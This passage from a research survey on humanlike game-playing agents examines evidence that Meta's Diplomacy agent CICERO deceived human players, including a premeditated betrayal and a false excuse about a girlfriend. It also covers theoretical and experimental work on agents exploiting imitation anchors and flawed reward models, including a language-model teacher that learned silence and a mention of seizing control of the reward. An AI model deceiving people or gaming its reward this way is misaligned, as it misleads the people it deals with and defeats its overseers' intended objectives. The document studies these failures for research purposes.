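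BRBot, which was trained to exploit an imitation policy, got worse reviews for cooperation. Expert 1 noted that it signaled friendship to all its neighbors at once, which gave none of them any useful information. Expert 3 saw it support other players' moves into its own supply centers. These reviews fit the idea that an agent with a more realistic model of people is a better ally, although the agents also differed in other ways.

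### The dispute over CICERO's honesty

In full-press Diplomacy, players make explicit promises, which an agent can break. Meta presented CICERO as mostly honest. Bakhtin and colleagues write that basing each message on the action CICERO intends to play "maximizes Cicero's honesty" and its ability to coordinate. Meta AI also claimed that people often preferred working with CICERO to working with other human players, but its announcement gave no figures.

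In Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, Andrew Goff, an expert player who worked on the project, says CICERO performed better when it did not lie. He says it tended not to volunteer information but usually answered direct questions honestly, even about an attack. He argues that admitting an attack does the attacker little harm and makes later promises of peace more believable.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, dispute this account. They define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than truth. This definition covers patterns of behavior and does not require a system to have beliefs or intentions. They read transcripts of CICERO's games and found several cases of deception that Meta's paper had not reported.

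In the most serious case, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England its support if anyone invaded there. Once England trusted this promise, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated, because the plan with Germany came before the promise to England. CICERO finished the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

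In another case, CICERO agreed with England to keep an area free of units, but soon changed course and suggested to Germany that they attack England. In a different game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and explained that it had expected Russia to attack first. CICERO also told a lie unrelated to strategy. After a technical failure kept it offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

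Meta did not contest the claims about deception, according to an AFP report in the Taipei Times (2024). It replied that CICERO was "purely a research project", trained only to play Diplomacy, and that Meta had no plans to use the research in its products. This reply addresses concerns about how Meta might use the system but does not defend the claim that CICERO was honest.

The transcripts show that CICERO sometimes misled people badly, but not how often, because Park and colleagues selected the examples and did not calculate a rate.

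### How often did CICERO mislead people?

Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to measure this in their 24 games between people and CICERO. Each game had two to four human players, with copies of CICERO in the other seats. Unlike the opponents in Meta's league, these players knew from the start that they would face a program. They had ten minutes to negotiate each turn.

The researchers measured broken commitments with a program that extracts promised orders from messages. If Germany agrees to move to Sweden and then enters a different order, the program counts a broken commitment. To measure persuasion, they asked people to enter their planned orders before negotiating, and used CICERO's logged intents as its planned orders. Persuasion succeeded if the recipient entered a suggested order they had not already planned.

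| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO to a human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| CICERO to another CICERO | 0.57% | 7.0% |
| Human to CICERO | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Human to another human | 1.5% | 21.1% |

By this measure, CICERO broke its word to people about half as often as they broke theirs to one another. It was also about half as persuasive as a human and about half as easy to persuade. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says that CICERO "doesn't significantly react to what other players are saying." His claim is stronger than Meta's own test justifies, since CICERO gave more coordinated supports after negotiating than before, but it fits with how rarely people persuaded CICERO to change its orders.

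The figures for broken commitments are rough. In a check of about 4,800 messages, the program flagged 39, and experts confirmed only 20 of them. It also missed eight that the experts found. The rates are counted per message rather than per promise, so a player who chats a lot and promises little will look more reliable. CICERO sent nearly three times as many messages as the humans did in total, though it held more of the seats.

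The program also detects only promises about particular orders, so it misses false offers of alliance. It looks back no further than the previous message. Most of the cases Park and colleagues describe involve alliances or general promises of protection, which this method would probably miss. CICERO could therefore break fewer promises about specific moves than people do and still mislead its allies about its wider plans.

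People nonetheless marked 14.4% of CICERO's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other humans. These suspicions are poor evidence about CICERO's honesty, because people were bad at spotting lies. Human senders admitted to 45 lies in messages to one another, and the recipients caught only five. Players also knew that a program was present and usually recognized it by the end of a game, which may have made them more suspicious.

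A survey after the games gives more evidence of whether people wanted CICERO as a partner. For the 42 responses, the table combines the two levels of agreement into one category and the two levels of disagreement into another. The remaining responses were neutral.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| I was able to make plans with other players | 33% | 31% |
| I was able to make plans with the AIs | 29% | 52% |
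| Human players communicated transparently | 45% | 21% |
| AI players communicated transparently | 17% | 38% |
| I enjoy talking with the AIs | 14% | 52% |

These answers do not support Meta's claim that people often favored CICERO. The claim may still be true of the league, where players had not been told about the program and negotiated for only five minutes a turn. If so, people favored CICERO as a partner partly because they did not know what it was.

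People admitted to 273 lies in messages to CICERO, compared with 45 in messages to other humans. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both numbers by all the messages that humans sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%. Dividing by the messages sent to each kind of recipient gives about 5.3% and 2.0%, a smaller but still clear difference. CICERO's model of human behavior came from games between people, so it could underestimate how often people will lie to a player they know is a program.

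### How a sincere message becomes false

A message can match CICERO's plan when CICERO sends it and still mislead the recipient by the end of the turn. Suppose CICERO is playing Germany and plans to move a fleet to Sweden. It tells England, and England orders a unit to support the move. France then sends a threatening message, and CICERO replans and enters an order that puts the fleet in Denmark instead. Unless CICERO tells England about the change, England will waste its support on a move that never happens.

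Wongkamjan and colleagues count a case like this as deception because it changes what the listener believes and does, although it is not a lie in the usual sense. People do this too. In one of the study's games, a human playing France agreed to keep out of Burgundy, marked the message as truthful, and then moved in.

When CICERO replans, the only penalty for contradicting an earlier message comes indirectly from the anchor, and it is small. Even if people are 100 times as likely to keep a promise as to make a particular move that breaks it, CICERO will make that move for a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points in expected score.

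A human player would also weigh the loss of trust in later turns. CICERO's value function can reflect that neighbors fight back after an attack, but it was trained on games without messages, so it assigns the same value to a surprise attack whether or not the attack also broke a promise.

Replanning does not explain every case. Park and colleagues point out that CICERO made its promise about the North Sea after it had planned the invasion with Germany. One possible explanation is that the planner chooses only an intent's orders for the current turn, while a model that imitates humans produces those for later turns. An offer to defend England if someone attacks may therefore not correspond to any plan.

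However, the language model receives all of CICERO's conversations as input, so it had access to the plot with Germany when it wrote to England. Bakhtin and colleagues also acknowledge that the model had few examples of honest messages announcing an attack to its victim, because people seldom write them. The filter that blocks messages likely to lose CICERO points makes such messages even rarer, because it tends to remove those that reveal an attack.

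*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classes CICERO as deceptive based on what its messages cause others to believe. The paper accepts that Meta designed CICERO to be honest, and attributes the deception to pursuing a goal through conversation in a game where players do worse if they reveal hostile plans.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on what counts as honesty. CICERO does fairly well if honesty means describing the orders it currently plans to give, but worse if honesty also requires correcting statements that are no longer true or not leaving an ally with a false sense of security.

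### What can a human anchor preserve?

A human anchor reproduces what people tend to do, whether or not it is admirable. If half of all players attack a trusting neighbor in some position, the anchor gives the attack a probability of one half, and the penalty does not discourage it. Search then chooses the attack whenever it has the higher expected score. The anchor can therefore preserve honesty only where people in the data were mostly honest and λ is large enough to outweigh the gain from lying.

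Diplomacy players lie less than the game's reputation suggests. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, human players marked only about 4% of their messages as lies. Goff told Vice that the best players learn that lying is a poor strategy, but that the language model still had to overcome the amount of human lying in the data. CICERO's developers addressed this mainly by excluding probable lies when they trained the model that infers intents. This helped keep CICERO's messages consistent with its orders, but the games used to train the anchor for its actions still contained betrayals.

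Removing every lie from the training data would not make an imitation policy honest, because the policy learns which words suit a conversation, and whether those words are true can depend on facts about the speaker. Many players who wrote excuses like the one about the girlfriend in the training games were probably telling the truth. The same words were false when a program used them, because it was not in the writer's situation.

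### Language models without a human-anchored planner

General language models can now play full-press Diplomacy by writing both the messages and the orders, without a human-anchored planner choosing moves first. Even models with 24 billion parameters can finish games. It is much less clear how honestly they treat people. Richelieu's reported advantage over CICERO is in game results, and DipLLM sends no messages. A rate of broken commitments measured in games among language models would also not be comparable to CICERO's 0.76% rate with people, because models may make different promises to one another and respond to them differently.

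The conduct of language models that simply write messages is also harder to check, because they leave no record of what they intended. CICERO records an intent for every message, so researchers can compare what it said with what it planned at that moment. Wongkamjan and colleagues had human players enter their planned orders before negotiating, and a model could be required to do the same. Researchers could then see whether a promise was false from the start or the plan changed later, and compare the results with CICERO's in games against similar human opponents.

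## How can one measure whether an agent plays like a human?

Researchers have called the Maia networks humanlike because they predict people's moves, Diplodocus because experts judged it to be, and CICERO because its opponents seemed to take it for a person. An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Top-1 accuracy and cross-entropy

Suppose 60% of people choose action A in some position and 40% choose B. The table compares four policies. "Agreement in play" is how often an action sampled from the policy matches the choice of a randomly chosen person. Lower cross-entropy is better.

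| Policy | Top-1 accuracy | Agreement in play | Cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 60% | 60% | infinite |
| A 90%, B 10% | 60% | 58% | 0.98 |
| A 60%, B 40% | 60% | 52% | 0.67 |
| A 40%, B 60% | 40% | 48% | 0.75 |

The 60/40 policy plays exactly as people do, yet it agrees with a given person only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), which is also how often two people agree with each other. The policy that always plays A agrees 60% of the time, so it predicts people's choices more accurately, but it is less humanlike because it never makes the choice that 40% of people make.

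The first three policies have the same top-1 accuracy because A is the most probable action in all of them. The 90/10 policy does better than the 40/60 policy on top-1 accuracy but worse on cross-entropy.

A policy given only the position cannot exceed 60% top-1 accuracy here. Over a whole test, the ceiling is the share of people who play the most popular move, averaged over all positions. If everyone plays the same move in half of the positions and people split 60–40 in the rest, the ceiling is 80%. Extra information can raise this ceiling. For example, if the people who choose A are exactly those who are short of time, a model that is also given the clock could predict every choice.

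For the same reason, cross-entropy has a floor, which is 0.67 in the example. Nobody knows the accuracy ceiling or the cross-entropy floor for chess, because most positions after the opening occur only once in the records. So it is unclear how much a better model could improve on today's accuracy of just under 60%.

Cross-entropy is the better measure of how closely a policy matches the whole range of human choices. But both measures score one decision at a time, so they do not show whether an agent's choices fit together over a game.

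### Skill levels and individual players

Testing accuracy separately for each skill level shows whether an agent resembles beginners, experts or neither. Comparing accuracy across levels is harder. In tests by Jacob and colleagues, Maia's accuracy was about two percentage points higher for players rated 1900 than for those rated 1100. This may only be because stronger players agree with one another more often, which raises the highest accuracy that any agent can reach.

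An agent can also predict the moves of players at a certain level without playing at that level itself. Jacob and colleagues note that Go programs trained purely by imitation have not passed the middle of the expert range on online servers, although they learned from games by top experts and masters. A good test therefore also compares the agent's results with those of the people it imitates.

Averaging over many people can make an agent stronger than the people it imitates. Suppose ten beginners each blunder in a different one of ten equally common kinds of position. In every kind of position, nine of the ten play the right move. A policy that always picks the most common move therefore never blunders, although every beginner blunders a tenth of the time. Its top-1 accuracy is 90%, the highest possible. This probably explains why the weakest Maia networks seem to outplay the people they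 imitate.

If the policy instead draws its moves in proportion to human choices, it blunders as often as the beginners do, but it doesn't play like any one of them. Each beginner keeps making the same mistake, while the policy blunders occasionally in all ten kinds of position. An opponent could learn to exploit a beginner's repeated mistake, but the policy has no consistent weakness of this kind.

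To test whether an agent plays like a particular person, researchers have to compare it with that person's own games. Lin's dissertation, *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), proposes a general measure for this that groups similar situations into a limited number of states and compares what two players do in the same states. Lin applies it to racing games, Atari games and Go, where one test is to identify individuals among 200 players.

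This kind of measure assumes that players are fairly consistent, and it has little data to compare if two players rarely reach similar situations. Lin also separates differences in how players decide from differences in what results. Two players might both choose A, one by calculation and one from habit, and then act differently when the situation changes.

### Whole games

Tests of accuracy use positions from human games. After each prediction, the test moves on to the next recorded position, whatever move the model chose. In a real game, the agent's own moves affect which positions it faces later. If each of its moves has a 1-in-50 chance of being one that no human would make, the agent has a 55% chance of making at least one such move in 40 turns. After that, it may face positions that the test never covered.

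*Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared whole sequences of agents' behavior with human demonstrations. The agents controlled a simulated robot hand that had to open a door, hammer a nail, twirl a pen or move a ball. An agent scored 0 if its behavior was as unlike the demonstrations as a random agent's, and 1 if it was as close to the demonstrations as they were to one another.

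An imitation policy scored 0.49 for its sequences of actions but 0.16 for its sequences of states, and it completed 11% of the tasks. This is consistent with small errors carrying it into situations missing from its training data. However, it learned from fewer than 25 demonstrations per task, so more data might have helped.

Similar movements do not guarantee a similar result. In the hammer task, one of Guo and colleagues' agents scored 0.92 for its actions without ever completing the task. Another completed it every time but scored only 0.37.

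Researchers can also compare statistics over whole games, but the result depends heavily on which statistic they choose. In their study of CICERO, Bakhtin and colleagues counted how often each player supported other players' units. CICERO and its human opponents both did so 6.9 times per game, while Diplodocus-High would have done so 7.4 times in the same positions. CICERO matched people on this count but had fewer coordinated supports, in which the supported player makes the expected move.

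An agent can also match the human average without playing like any individual person. If half of all players attack their neighbor in the first year of every game and the other half never do, an agent that decides by a coin toss matches the average attack rate, although no person plays that way.

### Did CICERO's opponents recognize it?

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed that a machine passes a test of intelligence if a person who converses with it cannot tell it from a human. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025) reports that adaptations of this test are the most common way to judge whether computer-controlled video game characters are believable.

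CICERO's league games informally tested whether it could pass as human. The website told its users in general terms that it took part in AI research and that some kinds of games included AI agents. But the researchers waited until after the experiment to tell all the participants about CICERO, because they expected people to treat a known program differently. Several players in earlier no-press games said they had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it, though they often failed.

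Bakhtin and colleagues report that no message sent during the 40 games showed that a player thought CICERO was a program. One player wrote in a chat after a game that one of CICERO's accounts might be a bot, but the other players in the league did not identify it as one.

This shows that CICERO's conversation was good enough not to attract attention in fast games. Players might still have recognized it as a program if they had been asked to try. People who do not expect a program have little reason to look for one, and a suspicious player might have kept quiet.

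Wongkamjan and colleagues told players that a program was taking part and asked them to guess whether each opponent was human. They scored the guesses with the *F-score*, which combines the share of "program" guesses that were right with the share of programs that the player identified. It averaged 0.58 after the first movement turn and 0.81 at the end of the game. People who had never played against CICERO before reached 0.77.

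The researchers conclude that people can reliably, if not perfectly, identify CICERO once they know such agents exist. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a person who faces four copies of CICERO and two humans, and calls all six programs, gets an F-score of 0.8 without distinguishing programs from humans. Roughly two thirds of each person's opponents were copies of CICERO, so the final score may be no better than this. The rise in scores during the game could mean that players learned to recognize CICERO, or only that they became more willing to call an opponent a program.

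There was at least one clue to find. CICERO sent about 205 messages per seat in these games, and the humans sent about 107.

### Judging agents from video

Guo and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They showed 19 people pairs of videos, one of a human demonstration and one of an agent doing the same task, and asked which showed the human. Each person judged every agent once per task. If people could not tell the difference, they would pick the agent half the time.

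The most successful agent chose from a library of short action sequences learned from human demonstrations. This restriction kept its behavior close to human behavior without a KL penalty. The table compares it with three other agents.

| Agent | Judges picked it over the human | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning restricted to human sequences | 39% | 52% |
| The same algorithm without the restriction | 24% | 68% |
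| Imitation only | 24% | 11% |
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 19% | 19% |

The restriction made the agent more convincing but less successful. Guo and colleagues say that people struggled to distinguish their restricted agents from humans, but judges shown the best one still identified the human 61% of the time. With 76 judgments per agent, that figure has a standard error of about six points, so the judges probably did better than chance.

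In a second test, the same people picked the more humanlike of two videos, either of which could show an agent. The human demonstrations won 74% of their comparisons and the best agent won 71%. These figures look almost equal because both include easy wins against the weaker agents, so the direct comparison between the human demonstrations and the best agent is more informative.

Judges of this kind can notice oddities that a success rate doesn't measure. In the door task, the unrestricted agent succeeded 96% of the time, but it pressed the handle with the back of its hand. One judge described it as "glitching its hand through the door handle." Such faults are easy to see on video, but it would be much harder to judge from a replay whether the strategy in a long game was human.

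A program can also judge whether an agent plays like a human. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* presents a method that learns from data to distinguish people from bots in a tactical war game. A program can examine many more games than a person can, and it may detect patterns that no human opponent would notice.

*Learning to Play* (2026) points out that Turing's test measures whether people think a machine behaves like a human, and that it penalizes machines for appearing inhumanly smart. This is a particular problem for agents meant to be stronger than people, because they might have to play worse to pass.

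### Expert ratings

Experts can judge qualities that are hard to quantify, such as whether a plan makes sense over several years of a Diplomacy game, and explain what seems wrong. But they can disagree, as the three who reviewed Diplodocus did. Those three also compared the programs with one another, so their choice of the most humanlike one does not show how closely its play resembled a person's.

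Experts may also mistake good play for human play. The three reviewers chose a Diplodocus agent for both. The ratings of CICERO's messages have a similar limitation, because experts marked whether a message was notably better than an average human's. In another blind test, participants compared 121 pairs of opening messages and, in 73% of cases, preferred the version for which the language model had first seen examples written by experts. Those messages may well have been better than most people's, and therefore less typical.

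### Which measure suits which aim?

If the aim is to predict people, cross-entropy on new games by players of the right level is the most useful measure, especially when a planner will use the predictions. Suppose a neighbor chooses A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and a move gains one point if the neighbor chooses A and loses two if the neighbor chooses B. A model that always predicts A has the same top-1 accuracy as a model that gives the true probabilities, but a planner using the first model would expect the move to gain one point, when it actually loses 0.2 points on average.

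An agent meant to cooperate with people has to be tested with people. Most of the moves on which it agrees with a human matter little, while one misunderstanding can badly hurt the result. In Hanabi, an agent could choose the human move on nearly every turn and still lose all the points by misreading three hints. The score it achieves with human partners reflects such mistakes, and a survey can show whether those partners would want to play with it again.

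Accuracy measures how well an agent predicts people, so whether people understand the agent has to be tested separately. In the first example, the policy that always plays A is the least humanlike by cross-entropy but the easiest to predict. Researchers could test understanding by asking people to guess or explain the agent's next move. Jacob and colleagues cite evidence that people find the play of self-trained programs hard to understand even when they can query the program's analysis.

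These measures are weak evidence of safety, which often depends on rare actions. Suppose an agent copies people perfectly except that it does something disastrous in one position out of a thousand. Its top-1 accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, about the standard error in Jacob and colleagues' chess tests. If it instead gives a disastrous action a probability of 0.1% in every position, its cross-entropy rises by only 0.001 nats. Passing as human can also be a risk in itself. Guo and colleagues warn that people could use humanlike agents to deceive others or to cheat in competitive games. Testing for safety would require looking for harmful actions directly, including in situations that the agent reaches but people never do.

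## What does a penalty for leaving human play guarantee?

Tests only sample what an agent does, so they can easily miss a rare harmful action. A proof that the agent stays within certain limits would be more reassuring. A penalty for leaving human play could offer one if the penalty keeps the agent close to its anchor policy, the anchor behaves as people do, and people behave acceptably. But the penalty may be too weak to keep the agent close, and the anchor may be a poor model of people. Where the agent leaves the anchor, it relies on reward estimates that may be wrong.

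### How far can the agent move?

Jacob and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between piKL's average policy and the anchor ends up no larger than D/λ, where D is the range of possible rewards. Diplomacy scores lie between 0 and 1, so the bound for that game is 1/λ. The table also shows how much more expected score an action needs to become as likely as one that people choose 1,000 or a million times as often. The extra score needed is λ times the natural logarithm of that ratio.

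| λ | Limit on KL (nats) | Gain that offsets 1,000 to 1 | Gain that offsets a million to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.69 | 1.38 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.069 | 0.14 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.0069 | 0.014 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.0007 | 0.0014 |

Even 10 nats is a loose limit, because an agent that always played an action people choose once in 22,000 times would be within it. A λ of 0.1 still gives some protection. An action that people are a million times less likely to choose than another would have to be worth 1.38 more to compensate, which is more than a whole game is worth.

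Diplodocus chooses nearly all its orders with λ = 0.0001. This limits its divergence from human play to 10,000 nats, which excludes nothing in practice. An advantage of 0.14 percentage points is enough to offset a million-to-one human preference for a different order, and the value network's errors are probably larger than that. The penalty on the agent's own orders can therefore hardly explain why experts found its play humanlike.

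Other parts of the agent explain more of its humanlike play. During a game, the search in Bakhtin and colleagues' agent chooses from up to 30 actions per player, drawn from the policy network trained in self-play. That network learned from players who were penalized for departing from human play, so it seldom proposes an action that almost no human would consider. The agent's opponent model and value function are also based on fairly humanlike players, which favors plans that work with people.

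None of these influences has a proven limit. The expert who called Diplodocus-Low the most humanlike agent also noted that it made some plays one would not expect from a person.

### What if the anchor is wrong?

Even a planner that never left its anchor would repeat the blunders and betrayals in the human records. The anchor also only imitates people, and it has the least evidence of what they would do in situations the records do not cover. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a capable agent can exploit this uncertainty.

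Suppose people never press a certain button, but the imitation policy presses it 1% of the time. Training hardly corrects this, because it minimizes the KL divergence from the human policy to the imitation policy, which is only 0.01 nats here. An agent that copies the imitation policy exactly receives no penalty, yet the KL divergence from its policy to the human policy is infinite, because it sometimes presses a button that people never press. If the button brings a reward, the agent can press it every time with a penalty of λ × log 100, or 0.46 at λ = 0.1.

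Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people act. It starts by giving simpler hypotheses more weight, halving a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in the program that describes it. It then updates the weights as it observes people's behavior.

Suppose, to illustrate the proof, that no recorded Diplomacy game lasted past the game year 1950. One hypothesis is that people will always play as they have so far, and another is that they will do so until 1950 and then play whatever maximizes some particular reward. Both make the same predictions for every recorded game, so they can't be told apart from the records. Written as a program, the second hypothesis is longer only because it has to specify the date, the reward and a way to search for the best policy.

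If this took just 20 extra bits (a real program would need more), the second hypothesis would keep at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the first one's weight. An agent that starts maximizing the reward in 1950 would then diverge from the imitator by at most 20 × log 2, or about 14 nats, over the rest of its life. Once the agent has acted in the new way for a while, the imitator assigns high probability to it continuing, so later actions add little to the divergence.

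More data helps, but very slowly. Simple unprecedented events become rarer as data accumulates, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem assumes an ideal imitator that no computer can run, and a neural network may not assign some probability to every simple hypothesis as the ideal imitator does. The theorem also assumes that the agent can find the policy that maximizes its reward. The result is alarming only if nearly maximal reward is bad, for example because the agent can get it by seizing control of the reward itself. In Diplomacy, the reward is the game score and the rules limit what an agent can do, so the worst outcome is that it stops playing like a human.

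### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument with Mixtral, an open language model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student, whose lines Mixtral generated. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on another model's score for how positive the reply was.

The anchor was Mixtral's prediction of what the teacher would write. The researchers capped the agent's total KL divergence from this anchor at 10 or 20 nats per conversation. They had trouble with a fixed penalty because the agent either found a rewarding strategy and then ignored the penalty, or never found such a strategy.

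With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies received a neutral score of 0.5. The first silences used much of the budget, but after them Mixtral gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent used little of what remained. With 10 nats, the agent followed the same strategy less consistently.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the anchor would do in only one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent's behavior was further from people's than from its anchor's. GPT-3.5, another language model, rated the anchor's conversations above the agent's in 85% of comparisons at 10 nats and 89% at 20.

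The experiment shows that an agent's behavior can change lastingly even when the total divergence is modest. It covers one task, with three agents per budget after the researchers discarded one that had learned too little. It also leaves a step of the theory untested, since silence is simple for reasons other than maximizing the reward. The effect could matter for game agents whose anchor depends on recent moves, as CICERO's does. If such an agent starts to play strangely, its anchor may assign a higher probability to further strange play.

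Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious anchor, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of human behavior assigns to it. If three such models give an action 5%, 1% and 0%, the anchor gives it 0%. As long as one of the plausible models is correct, the agent's divergence from people can't exceed its divergence from this anchor.

The probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a human for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an anchor for a large model. A player in a five-minute Diplomacy turn also could not easily stop to ask for help.

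### Searching with a flawed reward estimate

Even a perfect anchor would leave open what happens when the agent departs from it. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measured this with simulated robots. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

The planner starts from a policy that imitates demonstrations. It makes 256 alternatives by adding random noise to that policy's plan, estimates the reward of each with a learned model, and weights each one by exp(estimated reward / λ). It then carries out the first action of the weighted average. The weights follow piKL's formula, with the 256 noisy plans as the anchor, so a smaller λ favors plans with high estimated reward more strongly.

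The reward model learned from comparisons between pairs of short recordings. Either one of the researchers judged 300 pairs, or a program that made some mistakes judged 500. The table gives the average true reward for two tasks, opening a drawer and sliding a plate, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

| Planner | Drawer, human judgments | Drawer, program's judgments | Plate, program's judgments |
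|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 898 (10 of 10) | 898 (10 of 10) | 1,111 (10 of 10) |
| Plain average of the noisy plans | 852 (10 of 10) | 852 (10 of 10) | 1,051 (10 of 10) |
| Gentle search, λ = 3 | 851 (20 of 20) | 707 (18 of 20) | 950 (20 of 20) |
| Hard search, λ = 0.01 | 216 (0 of 20) | 504 (11 of 20) | 436 (15 of 20) |
| Hard search with the true reward | 1,090 (10 of 10) | 1,090 (10 of 10) | 1,139 (10 of 10) |

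When hard search used a reward model learned from human judgments, it earned 76% less true reward than imitation, and the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. The same search did better than imitation when it used the true reward, so the learned model caused the failure.

The usual check did not reveal this, because the model agreed with 97% of the human judgments held out from training. But the person could not tell apart the two items in 55 of the 300 pairs, and the planner relied on the order of items that close. In a recorded run, the robot arm pulled about 10 centimeters short of the handle.

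Search can help even with a learned reward. In a window-opening task, it improved the result regardless of how many comparisons the model had learned from.

In Diplomacy, dropping the penalty did far less damage, and HedgeBot still did well among imitators without it. Its candidate list probably helped by limiting it to actions that people plausibly choose, which lead to positions similar to those the value network had seen.

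Diplodocus has a further safeguard, because its value network trains on positions that its own search reaches. Bakshi and Bose tried something similar on the drawer task. When they took half of the 500 comparisons from the planner's own attempts, the true reward under hard search rose from 504 to 834.

### Why χ² differs from KL

Several researchers propose replacing the KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

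χ²(π‖τ) = Σₐ π(a) · ( π(a)/τ(a) − 1 )

KL averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, while χ² averages the ratio itself. The difference is greatest for actions that are very rare under the anchor. Suppose the anchor chooses an action once in a million times, and an agent chooses it 1% of the time but otherwise plays like the anchor. The agent's KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, but its χ² divergence is 100.

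χ² also leads to a simple guarantee. Let σ be the standard deviation of the errors in the reward estimates, measured over actions drawn from the anchor. Bakshi and Bose prove that the estimated gain from leaving the anchor differs from the true gain by at most σ · √χ². An error shared by every action doesn't matter, because it doesn't change the planner's choice. A planner that maximizes the estimated gain minus σ · √χ² will therefore never do worse on average than the anchor, since it can always stay there for a gain of zero.

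The guarantee depends on knowing σ. Bakshi and Bose estimated σ by ranking 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals by their true reward, and used the estimate to set the strength of the χ² penalty. With the reward models trained on the program's judgments, this planner succeeded in all 50 runs on each task and kept 94% of the imitation policy's reward on the drawer task and 86% on the plate task.

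These results are safe, mostly because the planner searched less, but they are not impressive. On both tasks, the planner did slightly worse than a plain average of the noisy plans and worse than imitation. With human judgments, it did not search at all. Changing the penalty without calibrating it did not help, since hard search with χ² weights also left the drawer shut in all 10 runs.

A real robot also has no access to the true reward, so a person would have to rank the proposals. When the researcher whose judgments had trained the model ranked them, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. It opened in all 10 when the other researcher ranked them, probably because that researcher did not have the same blind spots.

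### Rare but enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL penalty can fail completely if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose the chance that the estimate is too high by more than t is 1/t³. An agent can then raise its average estimated reward by about 10 in either of these ways:

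| Size of the errors it seeks out | How often it does so | KL from the anchor (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 | 1% of the time | 0.15 |
| More than 1,000,000 | 0.001% of the time | 0.0003 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, the agent can seek out larger errors less often and keep the same estimated gain, so the penalty shrinks toward zero. The agent otherwise acts like the anchor, so its true reward hardly changes. When errors are light-tailed, as in a normal distribution, large errors are so rare that the penalty for seeking them out exceeds the estimated gain.

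Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. They tested two reward models for language and found them mostly consistent with light tails. But they think the errors are probably not independent of the true reward, so they conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training with such models works.

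The extreme failure can't happen in Diplomacy if the value network's estimates stay between 0 and 1, because a bounded reward prevents it, as Kwa and colleagues note. But small errors can still mislead an agent whose penalty is as weak as Diplodocus's.

### What a strong penalty can prove

A strong KL penalty limits the harm in a single decision, however wrong the estimates are. Under piKL's formula, an action's probability is at most exp(D/λ) times its anchor probability, where D is now the gap between the highest and lowest estimates in that position. The table compares this factor, for a hypothetical gap of five percentage points, with piKL-HedgeBot's score among six imitators.

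| λ | Largest factor | Score among imitators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 21.1% |
| 0.01 | 148 | 44.2% |
| 0.001 | 5 × 10²¹ | 52.7% |
| 0.0001 | 10²¹⁷ | 49.7% |

At λ = 0.1, if the anchor chooses an action once in 1,000 times, the agent chooses it at most once in 600. No more than about 12% of the total probability can move from some actions to others. If the actions' true scores also span five points, the agent loses at most 0.6 points on average compared with the anchor, even if its score estimates are inaccurate.

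But at this level the penalty makes the agent much weaker. At λ = 0.01 the agent keeps most of its strength, but the factor of 148 would let a 1-in-1,000 action become 15% likely. At λ = 0.001, where anchoring to human play does not weaken the agent, the guarantee is too loose to rule anything out. In Diplomacy, then, almost no value of λ gives both strong play and a strong guarantee.

The trade-off looks better in Hanabi, chess and Go, where moderately regularized search made agents stronger and still predicted human moves about as well as imitation, or better. These results show that a stronger agent can stay close to human play on average, but they don't establish a limit on what it might do in an unusual position.

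A guarantee for each decision also guarantees little about where a long series of decisions will lead. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a program that controls insulin for simulated diabetes patients, with a reward that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The program can stay close to a sensible policy by giving slightly less insulin at every step, but patients' blood sugar eventually moves far outside the healthy range.

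Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize differences in how often the agent reaches each situation and takes a given action there. The table shows the true reward for the insulin task with each penalty at its best setting. Values closer to zero are better.

| Method | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Original policy | −72.6 |
| No penalty | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on each action | −73.4 |
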